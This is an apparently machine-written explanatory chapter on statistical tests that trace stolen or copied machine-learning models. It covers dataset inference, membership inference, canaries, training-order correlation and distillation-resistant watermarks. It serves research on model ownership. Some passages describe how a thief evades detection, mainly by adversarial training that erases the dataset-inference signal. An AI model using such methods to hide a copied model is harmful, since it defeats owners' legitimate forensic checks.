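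Maini and colleagues consider 50,000 training examples and 900 noise dimensions. With σ² set to 1, a training example's bonus is 900, and the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 6,700. An investigator with one example does best by putting the cutoff halfway, at 450, and is then right about 52.7% of the time (the paper reports 0.526). The paper's formula for membership inference, Φ(√(D/2m)), gives 0.538, where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. Both figures are barely better than chance. The formula's is higher because it gives the probability that a random training example has a larger margin than a random new one, which is an upper limit on what a single cutoff can achieve.

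Now suppose the owner averages the margins of all 50,000 training examples and compares the result with the average of 50,000 new ones. The bonus is still 900, but most of the crosstalk cancels, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of only about 42. The halfway cutoff is more than ten standard deviations from either case. The probability of a correct verdict is

Φ(√D / (2√2))

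which falls short of certainty by about 1 in 10²⁶. The size of the training set has dropped out of the formula, because a larger set adds crosstalk but also gives the owner more examples to average over.

This certainty requires her to reveal all her data. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, calculated what happens if she reveals only k examples and compares them with k new ones:

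probability of flagging an independent model = 1 − Φ(√(kD / 8m))

| Examples revealed, out of 50,000 | Independent models flagged |
|---|---|
| 50 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.04% |
| 50,000 | about 1 in 10²⁶ |

The test would miss copies at about the same rates. Szyller and colleagues also object to the 900 noise dimensions. If the features that reveal the label are weak, that much noise hides them, and under their assumptions a classifier would correctly label at most 63% of new examples. With ten noise dimensions, accuracy could reach 99.9%, but the test would then flag about 13% of independent models as copies, even with all 50,000 examples revealed.

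The theorem's assumptions cover only a special case of the linear model, and real networks can memorise far more than a linear classifier does. The theorem explains why pooling helps, but an owner can't use it to calculate how many examples she needs.

### Measuring the margin of a real network

A deep network has no simple formula for its margins, so the owner has to measure them. Maini and colleagues give a method for each kind of access to the network.

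For the white-box setting, Maini and colleagues have in mind a court dispute in which both sides hand over their models. A tester uses gradients to find the smallest change to an image that makes the network give it a particular other label. On CIFAR-10, she repeats this for each of the ten classes with three measures of the change's size, which gives 30 numbers per image.

With black-box access, she uses a method called Blind Walk. She moves the image in a random direction in small steps until the label changes and records the distance, giving up after 50 steps. She does this 30 times with different kinds of noise, which again gives 30 numbers. The method needs only labels, and 100 images take fewer than 30,000 queries.

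The Blind Walk usually gave clearer results, even though it uses less information. Almost any image can be altered by a tiny, carefully chosen change that fools the network, whether or not the network trained on that image. A gradient search finds such a change, while random walks measure how far, on average, the image can be changed before the network's prediction changes.

The owner then turns the distances into evidence:

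1. She measures the distances on her own model, for some of her private training images and for public images that the model never saw.
2. She trains a small network to turn the 30 distances into one score, low for private images and high for public ones.
3. She measures the distances on the suspect for equal numbers of private and public images, for example ten of each, and scores them all.
4. She runs a t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. If the private images score significantly lower, she declares the suspect stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

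### Results on image classifiers

Maini and colleagues tried this on copies made in several ways. The table shows approximate p-values with only ten private images revealed.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-100, black-box | CIFAR-100, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's model itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Stolen weights, fine-tuned | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Stolen weights, distilled with synthetic images | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
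| Stolen data, different network design | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Stolen data, labelled by the owner's model | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| Distilled from output probabilities | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |
| Distilled from labels alone | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |
| Independent | 0.68 | 1 | 0.55 |

For most kinds of copy, revealing fewer than 50 images brought the p-value below 0.01, which is the basis for the paper's claim of more than 99% confidence. Fine-tuning a stolen model did little to hide the copying. Copies distilled through the query interface were the hardest to recognise, which is unsurprising, since the thieves trained them on half a million photographs of their own and had access to the owner's data only indirectly, through the original model's outputs.

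Maini and colleagues treated one public ImageNet classifier as the owner's model and tested two others, AlexNet and Inception V3. Neither was copied from the owner's model, but all three were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The test flagged both with p-values of 10⁻³ or lower. It detects shared training data, so an owner who trained on public data can't use it to show that anyone copied her model.

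The test can detect copying even when a rival uses only part of the owner's data. On a dataset of house-number images, the researchers trained a rival's model on the rival's own images plus varying shares of the owner's. The p-value was 0.31 with none of the owner's images, 0.008 with 30% of them, and 0.003 with all of them. The measured effect was nearly the same at 30% as at 100%, so the test gives little indication of how much of the data the rival took.

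### Independent models that fail the test

The independent model used as a control in these experiments was easier to clear of copying than a real competitor's model would be. Szyller and colleagues point out that it had trained on the same public images that were used for comparison and for training the score. This makes it more confident about those images than about the owner's, which biases the test towards finding that it was not copied.

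A fairer experiment split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves. The owner trained on one half and an honest rival on the other, and the public test images again served for comparison. Both models were 87% accurate. With ten images revealed, the test wrongly flagged the rival with an average p-value of about 10⁻⁸, compared with about 10⁻¹⁸ for the owner's model. On CIFAR-100 the rival's p-value was about 0.01. Revealing more images made the false evidence stronger. Neither training the score on more data nor using a larger scoring network helped.

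Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Holmes*, found the same problem in networks that start from a public pretrained model, which is how most people now build image classifiers. They fine-tuned networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and tested whether each was a copy of the other. The test wrongly found copying all three times, with p-values between 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻⁴⁸.

The owner wants to know whether the suspect model is independent, but the t-test checks whether the suspect treats the private and public images alike. A p-value of 10⁻⁴⁸ for an innocent model rejects the hypothesis that it does. That amounts to rejecting independence only if nothing but training could make a model treat the two sets differently. Szyller and colleagues attribute the false accusation to the similarity of models trained on the same kind of data, and they prove a bound on how far the margins of two such models can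 differ. This can't be the whole explanation, because the innocent model was trained on neither set and would treat them differently only if the sets themselves differed, possibly in a way a person couldn't see.

Dataset inference can also produce false positives on text. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled one blogger's posts and divided them into three groups. They fine-tuned a language model on the first group, then tested whether it had trained on the second, using the third for comparison. The model had trained on neither, but the test wrongly indicated that it had trained on the second. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages per post and below 0.001 with ten or more. Passages from the same post resemble one another because they share a subject and vocabulary, so a test that treats each passage as independent evidence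 overstates the significance of small differences between the groups.

### Hiding a copy with adversarial training

A thief can also make the test miss a real copy. Szyller and colleagues considered a thief who steals the owner's whole dataset and trains a network of the same design on it, which should be an easy case for the owner. The thief uses adversarial training, which replaces each training image with a slightly altered version chosen to fool the network. The resulting network resists the small disturbances that the Blind Walk relies on.

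| | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | p-value, ordinary training | p-value, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 86% | 10⁻²¹ | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73% | 60% | 10⁻³¹ | 0.43 |

Evading detection lowers the stolen model's accuracy by 6 to 13 points. Letting the owner take up to 200 steps instead of 50 did not restore the signal. Szyller and colleagues expect the same method to work for a thief who distils the model through its query interface. A thief who has only the stolen weights would first need enough data to retrain them.

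The loss of accuracy is large for a thief who wants to sell a competitive classifier, but he could recover some of it with more data or better training methods. Adversarial training might also make the theft easier to detect with other tests. Earlier work cited by Szyller and colleagues found that ordinary membership inference is more effective against adversarially trained models that overfit. Szyller and colleagues suggest using it to strengthen dataset inference but did not test this.

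### What the owner has to hold back

Most of the false positives come from a poor comparison set. An owner can avoid them by setting aside a random part of her data before training, never training on it and keeping it secret. Suppose she flips a coin for each of 2,000 images and trains only on the heads. The developer of an independent model doesn't know how the coins landed, so that model's scores for heads and tails can differ only by chance. She scores all 2,000 images on the suspect model and records the difference between the two groups' averages. Then she shuffles the heads and tails labels 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large. If that happens 20 times, the p-value is about 0.002.

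This p-value is valid even for a rival whose data came from the same source, because it relies on the randomness of her coin flips, as the coin-flip test for planted responses does. She has to train the score on other images, since a score trained on which of the 2,000 were heads could reproduce the difference by itself. If her examples come in clusters, such as passages from one post or frames from one video, she should flip one coin per cluster.

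The held-out part has to stay private, because a copy that had also trained on it would behave the same way on both parts. Using the held-out data in one dispute may make it useless in later ones, since Zhao and colleagues note that a developer could train later models on any held-out data an owner discloses. As with a trigger set, the owner should publish a commitment to the split before she sees the suspect model.

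Few owners hold back texts in advance, and an owner who has already trained on everything has none left to use. Zhao and colleagues instead train a generator on the owner's texts to produce imitations for comparison. They then check whether adding the suspect model's signals separates real texts from imitations better than using the wording alone. Any improvement should come from the suspect model having trained on the real texts.

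Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) do something similar for image generators in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*. They redraw the owner's images with a different type of generator from the one under test and pass the originals through the same image encoder and decoder, so that both sets carry the same artefacts. They then estimate what share of the originals the suspect model trained on, which the test on house numbers could not show. For one generator with 1.5 billion weights, the estimated share was off by about six percentage points on average. The procedure took about 42 minutes on one graphics processor, while training a single shadow model for that generator would take more than 1,500 hours.

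Comparison with other models is a further safeguard. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), a test for image generators, has two conditions for declaring ownership. The suspect model must show memorisation of the owner's private images beyond a set false-positive rate, and the owner's model must reconstruct those images significantly better than any public reference model does. The second condition guards against relying on images that every good generator can reproduce. *Holmes* instead builds two altered versions of the owner's classifier to separate what is specific to its training images from what any network learns about the task. This method needs the suspect's output probabilities.

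Dataset inference therefore suits an owner whose training data is private and unlike anyone else's, such as a firm's own photographs of defects in its products. Szyller and colleagues warn that two companies may unknowingly buy similar data from the same vendor. In that case the owner needs the random split, and should also run the test on independently trained models from the same field before trusting it.

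Training data is less suitable as evidence when the model's owner must keep it private. Each query reveals a private example to the operator of the suspected copy, which may be illegal for medical or insurance records. Cryptographic methods can let a model answer a query without revealing it to the operator, but the operator would have to install the software, and a thief has little reason to do so.

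## Tracing a language model through its training data

A language model reveals less about its training data than an image classifier does. Developers often train a classifier on the same images dozens of times, but a large language model typically trains on trillions of tokens once, so a single document hardly changes the weights. An owner can still collect strong evidence by pooling faint signals from many texts or by using the training order, which only she has.

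### What one text reveals

With grey-box access, an investigator can compute a text's loss, which is the average of −ln p over its tokens. Models tend to have a lower loss on texts they trained on, but stock phrases have a low loss in almost any model. Researchers have developed several scores that adjust for this. Min-K% Prob uses only the least likely tokens. Others compare the loss with the text's compressed file size, the loss on a slightly altered version of the text, or the loss under another model.

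Some of these scores looked successful until researchers checked the comparison texts. A popular test collection, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as training data and later articles as new. Min-K% Prob reached an AUC of about 0.7 on it, so a random training text scored higher than a random new one about 70% of the time. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested the same score on Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. Pythia's training collection, the Pile, comes with a validation portion that the models never saw. When the Wikipedia texts came from the Pile's training and validation portions, the AUC was close to 0.5, no better than guessing.

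They then compared older Wikipedia articles from the validation portion with articles from after 2023. Pythia had trained on neither group, but Min-K% Prob again reached 0.7, so the score reflected older subjects and styles, not membership. Newer benchmarks such as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) control for confounders like this one.

These scores might be too crude. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* using the LiRA attack, which trains some models with an example and others without it. They trained over 4,000 language models with between 10 million and one billion weights, on training sets of up to 50 million documents, and used 128 of the models as references for each attack.

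When models were trained with one pass over a suitable amount of text, as is usual in practice, LiRA's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, with no steady trend across model sizes. The largest model scored 0.553. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA marked most confidently as training data for one model, 287 were not in its training data. No outsider can train 128 copies of a commercial model, so practical attacks should do worse than LiRA did here on comparable models. But commercial models are much larger, and larger models leaked more when Hayes and colleagues held the amount of data fixed.

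Repetition made membership easier to detect. For a model with 44 million weights, the detection AUC was 0.62 after one pass through the training data and 0.74 after two passes through half as many documents. For a larger model, it was 0.80 after ten passes. Documents from late in training were also easier to recognise than early ones, which matters for the training-order test below.

### Pooling many texts

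An AUC of 0.55 is too weak to judge one document, but pooling scores from many documents helps, as it does with classifiers. If the scores of training texts and new texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.55 means their averages differ by 0.18 standard deviations. Averaging over 1,000 texts of each kind would put the difference about four standard errors from zero. With an AUC of 0.51, the same certainty would take about 25,000 texts of each kind.

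Maini and colleagues adapted dataset inference to language models on this principle:

1. The data owner brings texts that she suspects the developer used, and private texts of the same kind that he can't have seen. She splits each group into parts A and B.
2. For part A, she computes 52 membership scores per text and fits a linear model that tells the suspected texts from the private ones. This finds out which scores work for her kind of text. Replacing words with synonyms, for example, gave a useful score on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts.
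3. She applies the linear model to up to 1,000 texts from each group in part B and runs a t-test on the results.
4. She repeats this with ten random splits and combines the ten p-values.

The test was run on each of the Pile's 20 parts. With the 12-billion-weight Pythia model and 1,000 texts, every part gave a p-value below 0.1, and many were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The test worked better on larger models and less well on models trained on data with duplicates removed.

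A limit of 0.1 would normally mean one false accusation in ten, but the combination rule makes it stricter:

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

The combined p-value is never smaller than the largest of the ten, and ten values of 0.05 combine to 0.40. This rule made the check for false positives easy to pass. Maini and colleagues compared halves of the validation texts, none of which the model had seen, and report p-values above 0.5 every time, but ten values of 0.07 are enough to give a combined value above 0.5. The halves were also alike by design. The check therefore confirms that the calculation works, but not that an author's unpublished drafts resemble her published books closely enough for the test to be reliable.

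The test also needs the suspect model's loss, so Maini and colleagues expect a court or a similar authority to get it from the developer. Two later methods use only the text that a model returns. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed dataset and measures how much its answers on the rest change. They change more if the model was already trained on the dataset. The method works only if the service lets customers fine-tune the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) can miss a developer who used fewer than half of the disputed texts.

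*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examines dataset inference as a way to find out whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it. It reports that the method can fail because of scale or distribution shift, meaning that the comparison texts differ in kind from the suspected ones.

### Why the owner needs her own randomness

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that better comparison texts can't fully solve this problem. To measure a false-positive rate directly, the accuser would have to train many models without the disputed text, using the developer's methods and the rest of the developer's data. The accuser doesn't know the methods or the data, and couldn't afford to train the models even if she did.

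An accuser with only one model can test it on many texts. This measures how often the test wrongly flags texts that model never saw, not how often it would wrongly accuse models that never saw the text in dispute. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which half of all models have a very low loss without having seen it, while every other unseen text has a high loss. A test that looks for low loss would falsely accuse half of all models of training on that text, but an accuser who checked the test on other unseen texts would find no false positives.

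Better-matched texts can be hard to sort into those a model was trained on and those it was not. Researchers have compared scientific papers from the month before a model's cut-off date, when its data collection ended, with papers from the month after. The two groups are alike, but the developer may have downloaded that archive a year earlier, in which case the model saw neither group. Some developers also add newer data after the official date.

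Comparing a published text with an unpublished draft can mislead a membership test, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". They also suppose that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from a model's training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data includes reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

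This objection is much weaker for a model owner whose data has never left her servers, because others can't have quoted it. If she also decided by coin flips which examples to train on, she knows how an independent model would behave without training one. An author or newspaper whose work is already public doesn't have this option, but can still add something random to future texts.

### Planting random text in documents

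Zhang and colleagues describe how a publisher could do this. Before releasing an article, she draws a string at random from a large set of candidates, for example all nine-digit numbers, and inserts it in the page. She later computes the suspect model's loss on every candidate, or on a random sample of them, and ranks them from lowest to highest. She accuses the developer only if her string is among the k lowest:

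false-positive rate ≤ k / number of candidates

If a model wasn't trained on the string that the publisher drew at random, its ranking of the candidates doesn't depend on her draw. The string then lands among the first k places with probability at most k divided by the number of candidates. This holds whatever the model's training data and methods, so the publisher doesn't need to know anything about the developer's data. She does need a string that nobody will repeat elsewhere, which is why Zhang and colleagues suggest random-looking text that readers don't see, such as a hidden element in the page's code. Such a string is called a canary.

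One canary in one article may leave no trace in a large model, so the publisher should use many. Suppose she puts a different canary in each of 200 articles, and the canaries rank at the 40th percentile on average. For an independent model, this average would have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about two points, so an average of 40 or lower would occur by chance about once in 2 million times.

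A developer may also clean or rewrite the pages before training. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) plants canaries that neither readers nor automated scanners notice, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after complete paraphrasing. Some of these canaries survive because they steer the topic of the text. But people can write about the same topic elsewhere, so a model could learn it without training on the marked pages. This is the Harry Potter problem, and it affects topic canaries more than random numbers.

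Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. A publisher can put a text watermark into her articles, which works much like a canary spread over the whole text. She can also get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which a model not trained on the passage is very unlikely to do by chance. But few texts can be extracted this way. Among the training documents that Hayes and colleagues identified correctly, even the easiest to extract would have taken over 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

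### The order of the training data

Most developers already randomise every training run by shuffling the data. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the shuffled order as evidence that a suspect model derives from the owner's. Their test relies on language models memorising recent examples better than early ones. Early experiments on Pythia suggested that order made no difference to memorisation, but according to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), later work with better methods found that it does.

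The owner takes a random sample of her training examples and notes the position of each in her run. She then gets the probability that the suspect model assigns to each example and computes Spearman's rank correlation between probability and position. This is a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of examples and dᵢ is the difference between an example's two ranks. Suppose the owner's model read five examples in the order 1 to 5, and the suspect's probabilities rank them 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 from lowest to highest. The differences are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

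If the suspect is independent, its probabilities are unrelated to the order that the owner's shuffle produced, and every other order was equally likely. To get a p-value, she can therefore keep the suspect's probabilities fixed, reorder the positions in all possible ways, and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the one she found. Of the 120 possible orders of five examples, eight give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 8/120, or 0.067.

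This p-value is exact and requires no assumption about the suspect's training data. Even if a rival trained on the same documents, his model would show no correlation with the owner's order as long as he shuffled them himself. Zhang and colleagues' objection doesn't apply either, because the owner shuffled the documents at random and her order influenced nothing that anyone published.

With many examples, the p-value can be estimated without listing the possible orders. For an independent model and n examples, the correlation averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1). With 100,000 examples that is 0.0032, so a correlation of 0.02 is 6.3 standard deviations from zero and has a p-value of about 1 in 8 billion. With 1,000 examples, the same correlation would be within one standard deviation of zero. The correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues found were mostly between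 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a great many examples.

### Why a reference model helps

Texts differ far more in how predictable they are than in how well a model remembers them. A recipe may have a much lower loss than a poem, wherever each came in the training run. To remove this noise, the owner subtracts the log-probability that an independent reference model gives to the same text, and correlates the difference with the position:

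ln p(example, suspect) − ln p(example, reference)

The p-value stays exact because the reference model is also independent of the owner's shuffle. If subtracting the reference cuts the spread of the numbers to a third, the correlation roughly triples and the owner needs about a ninth as many examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues found a similar reduction, by a factor of ten.

The choice of reference matters a great deal. They tested a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights against its own training order, using 20 million tokens each time:

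| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights, nearly the same data in another order | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion weights | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 0.001 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.008 |

Few owners have a second version of their model trained on the same data in a different order. But the smaller Pythia models worked better as references than the much larger Llama 3, so an owner could train a small model on her own reshuffled data and keep it as a reference.

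### Results on fine-tuned models

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models, nearly all fine-tuned, from two families whose developers published the order of their training data. The models have between 1 and 12 billion weights; 29 derive from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, the open models of the Allen Institute for AI. Their makers had used ordinary instruction training, training on human preferences, or averaging of several fine-tuned versions. The researchers used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for Pythia and between one and five million for OLMo.

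The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million for all but a few models, six according to the abstract and seven according to the paper's tables (four from Pythia and three from OLMo). The largest models had much lower p-values, down to 10⁻¹⁶¹ for a 12-billion-weight derivative. None of the six unrelated models used as controls had a p-value below 0.1.

All four Pythia exceptions are among the smallest models. Three of them had p-values between 0.03 and 0.64, so the test missed them. Their loss on general text had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, a rise in perplexity from about 20 to between 90 and 270. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the makers escaped detection only by badly damaging their models. That may overrate the test, because one of the three is a financial model, and someone building a specialized model may not care if it gets worse at everything else.

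Extensive further training weakened the signal but did not erase it. A Pythia checkpoint from halfway through the run was still clearly detectable in the version trained for twice as long, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁶. One OLMo model was trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the pass whose data order the researchers tested. They still found a p-value below 10⁻⁴, but needed 256 million tokens of queries.

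The test also uncovered a labelling mistake. According to EleutherAI's documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on the Pile without duplicates. The model's probabilities showed no correlation with the order of that dataset (p = 0.91) but a very strong one with the order of the version that includes duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

Kuditipudi and colleagues also applied the method from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, which compares models' answers, to two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data. The test gave a p-value of about 1 in 100,000 for the null hypothesis that the models were independent, even though they were.

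### When the service returns only text

An owner without access to the suspect model's probabilities can estimate them by sending it the first 16 tokens of a training example and checking whether its next token matches the one in the example. A single answer gives a very rough estimate, but the test needs only a ranking, and errors average out over millions of examples.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on an OLMo model with three million examples. The p-value was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ with one answer per example and 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ with four. They tested the original model rather than a fine-tuned copy, so the signal from a real suspect model would probably be weaker.

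The queries are cheap but easy to notice. The researchers estimate that querying a small OpenAI model with eight million short sequences would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices. Each sequence takes seven requests, for a total of 56 million. A service would have good reason to investigate a customer who sends millions of text fragments and asks for one token each time. The fragments also reveal part of the owner's training data to the service's operator.

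Sometimes the owner has only published text, such as the posts of a social media account, and no model to query. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer two tests for this case.

The test that needs less computation relies on models' tendency to repeat short phrases from recent training data. The owner counts how many phrases of up to eight tokens the text shares with each batch of her training data, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. The abstract's estimate that this takes several hundred thousand tokens is optimistic. For an unmodified Pythia model, the paper reports a median p-value of 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, which first fell below 0.05 with 1.28 million. After the model had trained for another 10% of its run, the p-value was still 0.044 with 19 million tokens.

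For the other test, the owner repeats the last part of her training run several times, shuffling the data differently each time. If the text comes from her model, it should be more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. In experiments with tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of the run was enough to trace 320 tokens of text to the original model with a p-value below 0.001. The test lost its power when the copier had fine-tuned the model on as little as 1% of the original amount of data, even with 32,000 tokens of text.

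The evidence from larger models is thinner. Kuditipudi and colleagues used three versions of an OLMo model with seven billion weights, which differed in the order of their last 50 billion training tokens. They generated text with one version and compared it with the other two. With 640 tokens, they report a median p-value of 0.0014, but they calculated this as if a spread estimated from only two models were known exactly. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate, I would put the p-value at about 0.12. A p-value calculated only by counting the three orders could not be below one in three.

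### What the owner has to keep

Every version of the test requires the owner to have a record of which examples her model read and when. She must also have shuffled them, at least within the stage of training she tests. A dishonest accuser could sort documents by the probabilities the suspect model assigns them and present the result as her training order, so an honest owner should publish a commitment to the order before she releases her model.

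Many companies would rather not reveal their training data in a dispute. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only the relative order of a harmless part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test would still be exact, but it would use fewer examples.

The test doesn't require the owner to change her model, as planting a fingerprint does, or to keep any data secret, as dataset inference does. But all the derivatives in these experiments inherited the owner's weights, so the results don't show whether the test would recognise a model distilled from hers.

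### Planting ordinary text

*EverTracer* combines planted marks with membership inference. The owner trains her model on some ordinary texts and later tests whether a suspect model has memorized them. The method uses no secret response, and its queries look like normal writing. Their average perplexity was between 22 and 83, depending on the texts and the model used to measure it, and was lower than that of common instructions to chatbots.

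In the experiments, the owner fine-tunes her model on 100 news texts with LoRA for 10 or 20 passes. She also fine-tunes a separate copy, the reference model, on 1,000 other texts from the same collection. To check a suspect, she makes ten altered versions of each planted text by replacing 30% of its tokens with similar ones. She then computes

drop = ln p(text) − average of ln p(altered versions)

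A model that has memorised the exact wording should show a large drop. Subtracting the drop under the reference model removes the effect of the text being easy or difficult. A planted text counts as remembered if its score passes a threshold that only 5% of unseen texts from the same collection pass.

Before any changes to the model, 97–100% of the planted texts passed. These are the shares that still passed after further fine-tuning, with texts from AG News, a collection of short news items, and from XSum, a collection of BBC articles:

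| Model | Planted texts | After Alpaca (52,000 instructions) | After ShareGPT (6,000 chats) | After Dolly (15,000 instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | AG News | 90% | 72% | 82% |
| Falcon | XSum | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Llama 2 | AG News | 79% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | XSum | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Mistral | AG News | 18% | 32% | 89% |
| Mistral | XSum | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | AG News | 19% | 19% | 38% |
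| Llama 3 | XSum | 96% | 96% | 91% |

The low figures are stronger evidence than they appear, because only 5% of the texts would pass by chance. If the planted and unseen texts differ only by chance and the threshold is accurate, 19 or more of 100 texts would pass on an independent model about once in 2 million tests, and 15 or more about once in 7,000. Pruning did more damage, leaving between 13% and 72% of the texts in Llama 2 still passing, depending on the method. A result of at least 13% would occur by chance about once in 700 tests.

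The method works much better with the reference model. After Llama 2 was trained on Alpaca, 79% of the planted texts passed with the reference model and only 12% without it. The main restriction is that the owner needs token probabilities from the suspect model. The choice of texts also matters, because planting AG News noticeably lowered the models' scores on general tests, while planting XSum hardly affected them.

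A random split, as in dataset inference, can make the owner's evidence as sound as that from a canary with almost no extra work. For example, she can gather 200 similar texts, plant a random 100 and publish a commitment to her choice.

In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) plant invented facts in a model so that its owner can identify it without needing probabilities. They write over 300 short stories about six members of two fictional families, with details such as a character's job, temperament and favourite food, and train the model on them for 300 passes. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each story and measures how many words its continuation shares with the real second half. She does the same with control texts and compares the scores.

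The paper reports results as AUC, where 50% means no evidence. The marked models scored 100% before fine-tuning. Afterwards, Llama 2 scored between 62% and 98%, Llama 3 between 73% and 81%, and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 between 92% and 100%. An unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%. That could be chance, but the family stories may also be slightly easier to continue than the control texts, which would matter for a score as low as 62%. Writing twice as many stories and planting a random half would settle the question.

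## Marks that carry over to models trained on outputs

Distilling a model means training a student model on its answers, without using its weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. When a competitor distils a model without permission, most of the marks its owner can plant in it do not carry over to the student.

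A signature in a model's weights does not carry over to a student trained on the model's outputs, because the student has its own weights. Trigger sets and secret prompts do not carry over either, because the rival training the student never queries the model with them. For example, an owner might train her classifier to label a swirl of colour "automobile". The rival sends photographs of cars and dogs, so he never collects that answer and his student isn't trained to give it.

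Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, watermarked a classifier with the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, then compared the units that responded to those images with the units that responded to ordinary ones. The two groups hardly overlapped. The network had in effect learned two unrelated tasks, and a rival's queries exercise only the ordinary one.

### Tying a classifier's mark to its task

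A model's owner can mark the answers that a rival collects. DAWN, a scheme from 2019, deliberately answers a small share of queries wrongly and records them. If a customer trains a model on the answers, that model learns the wrong ones too, and the recorded queries serve as its trigger set. DAWN uses a secret key to select these queries, so a customer who repeats a query gets the same answer.

If a service that sorts images into ten classes deliberately mislabels one image in 200, a rival who sends 50,000 images collects 250 wrong labels. An independently trained model would match about 28 of them if it guessed among the nine wrong classes, and a good model would match far fewer because it usually gives the right label. A model that reproduced 75 of them could not plausibly have been trained independently. But honest customers also get wrong answers, and a rival can look for the false labels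 by comparing the service's answers with another model's.

Entangled watermarks (EWE, 2021) do not change the service's ordinary answers. The owner trains her network so that trigger images and ordinary images produce similar activations. A student model that learns the main task from her network's answers should then also learn some of the trigger behaviour.

DeepTracer takes this further by building its triggers out of ordinary images:

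1. The owner groups the classes by the average activations of their images and picks four classes that are spread widely across the task.
2. She shrinks one image from each of the four and joins them into a single picture.
3. She labels all such pictures with the class that an unmarked network considers least likely for them.
4. She trains the network on these pictures and on ordinary images. An extra loss term pulls together the outputs of images with the same label and pushes different labels apart, much like the term that tidies the clouds in DeepSigns.
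5. She distils her own network, as a rival would. She keeps the pictures that both her network and this practice student label as planted but an unmarked network does not, and from these she takes the ones the student is surest about.

The table shows the drawbacks of this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. MEA-Defender is an earlier method that blends images from two classes.

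| Method | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Planted labels matched, unmarked | Planted labels matched, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 91.59% | 91.32% | 12.62% | 100% |
| EWE | 91.50% | 86.33% | 0.07% | 100% |
| MEA-Defender | 91.71% | 88.86% | 0.65% | 95.01% |
| DeepTracer | 91.55% | 91.49% | 0% | 100% |

These figures are for the owner's own network. Yang, Chen and colleagues report that DeepTracer's mark survived distillation by rivals better than the marks of earlier methods did, even when the rivals saw only labels.

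The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the owner discards every picture to which an unmarked network gives the planted label. She also cannot calculate a false-positive rate as she could for random labels on noise images. All her pictures carry the same label and show things that any clothing classifier recognises, so independent networks may well agree about them. She has to test many independent networks to estimate the rate.

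### How a text watermark works

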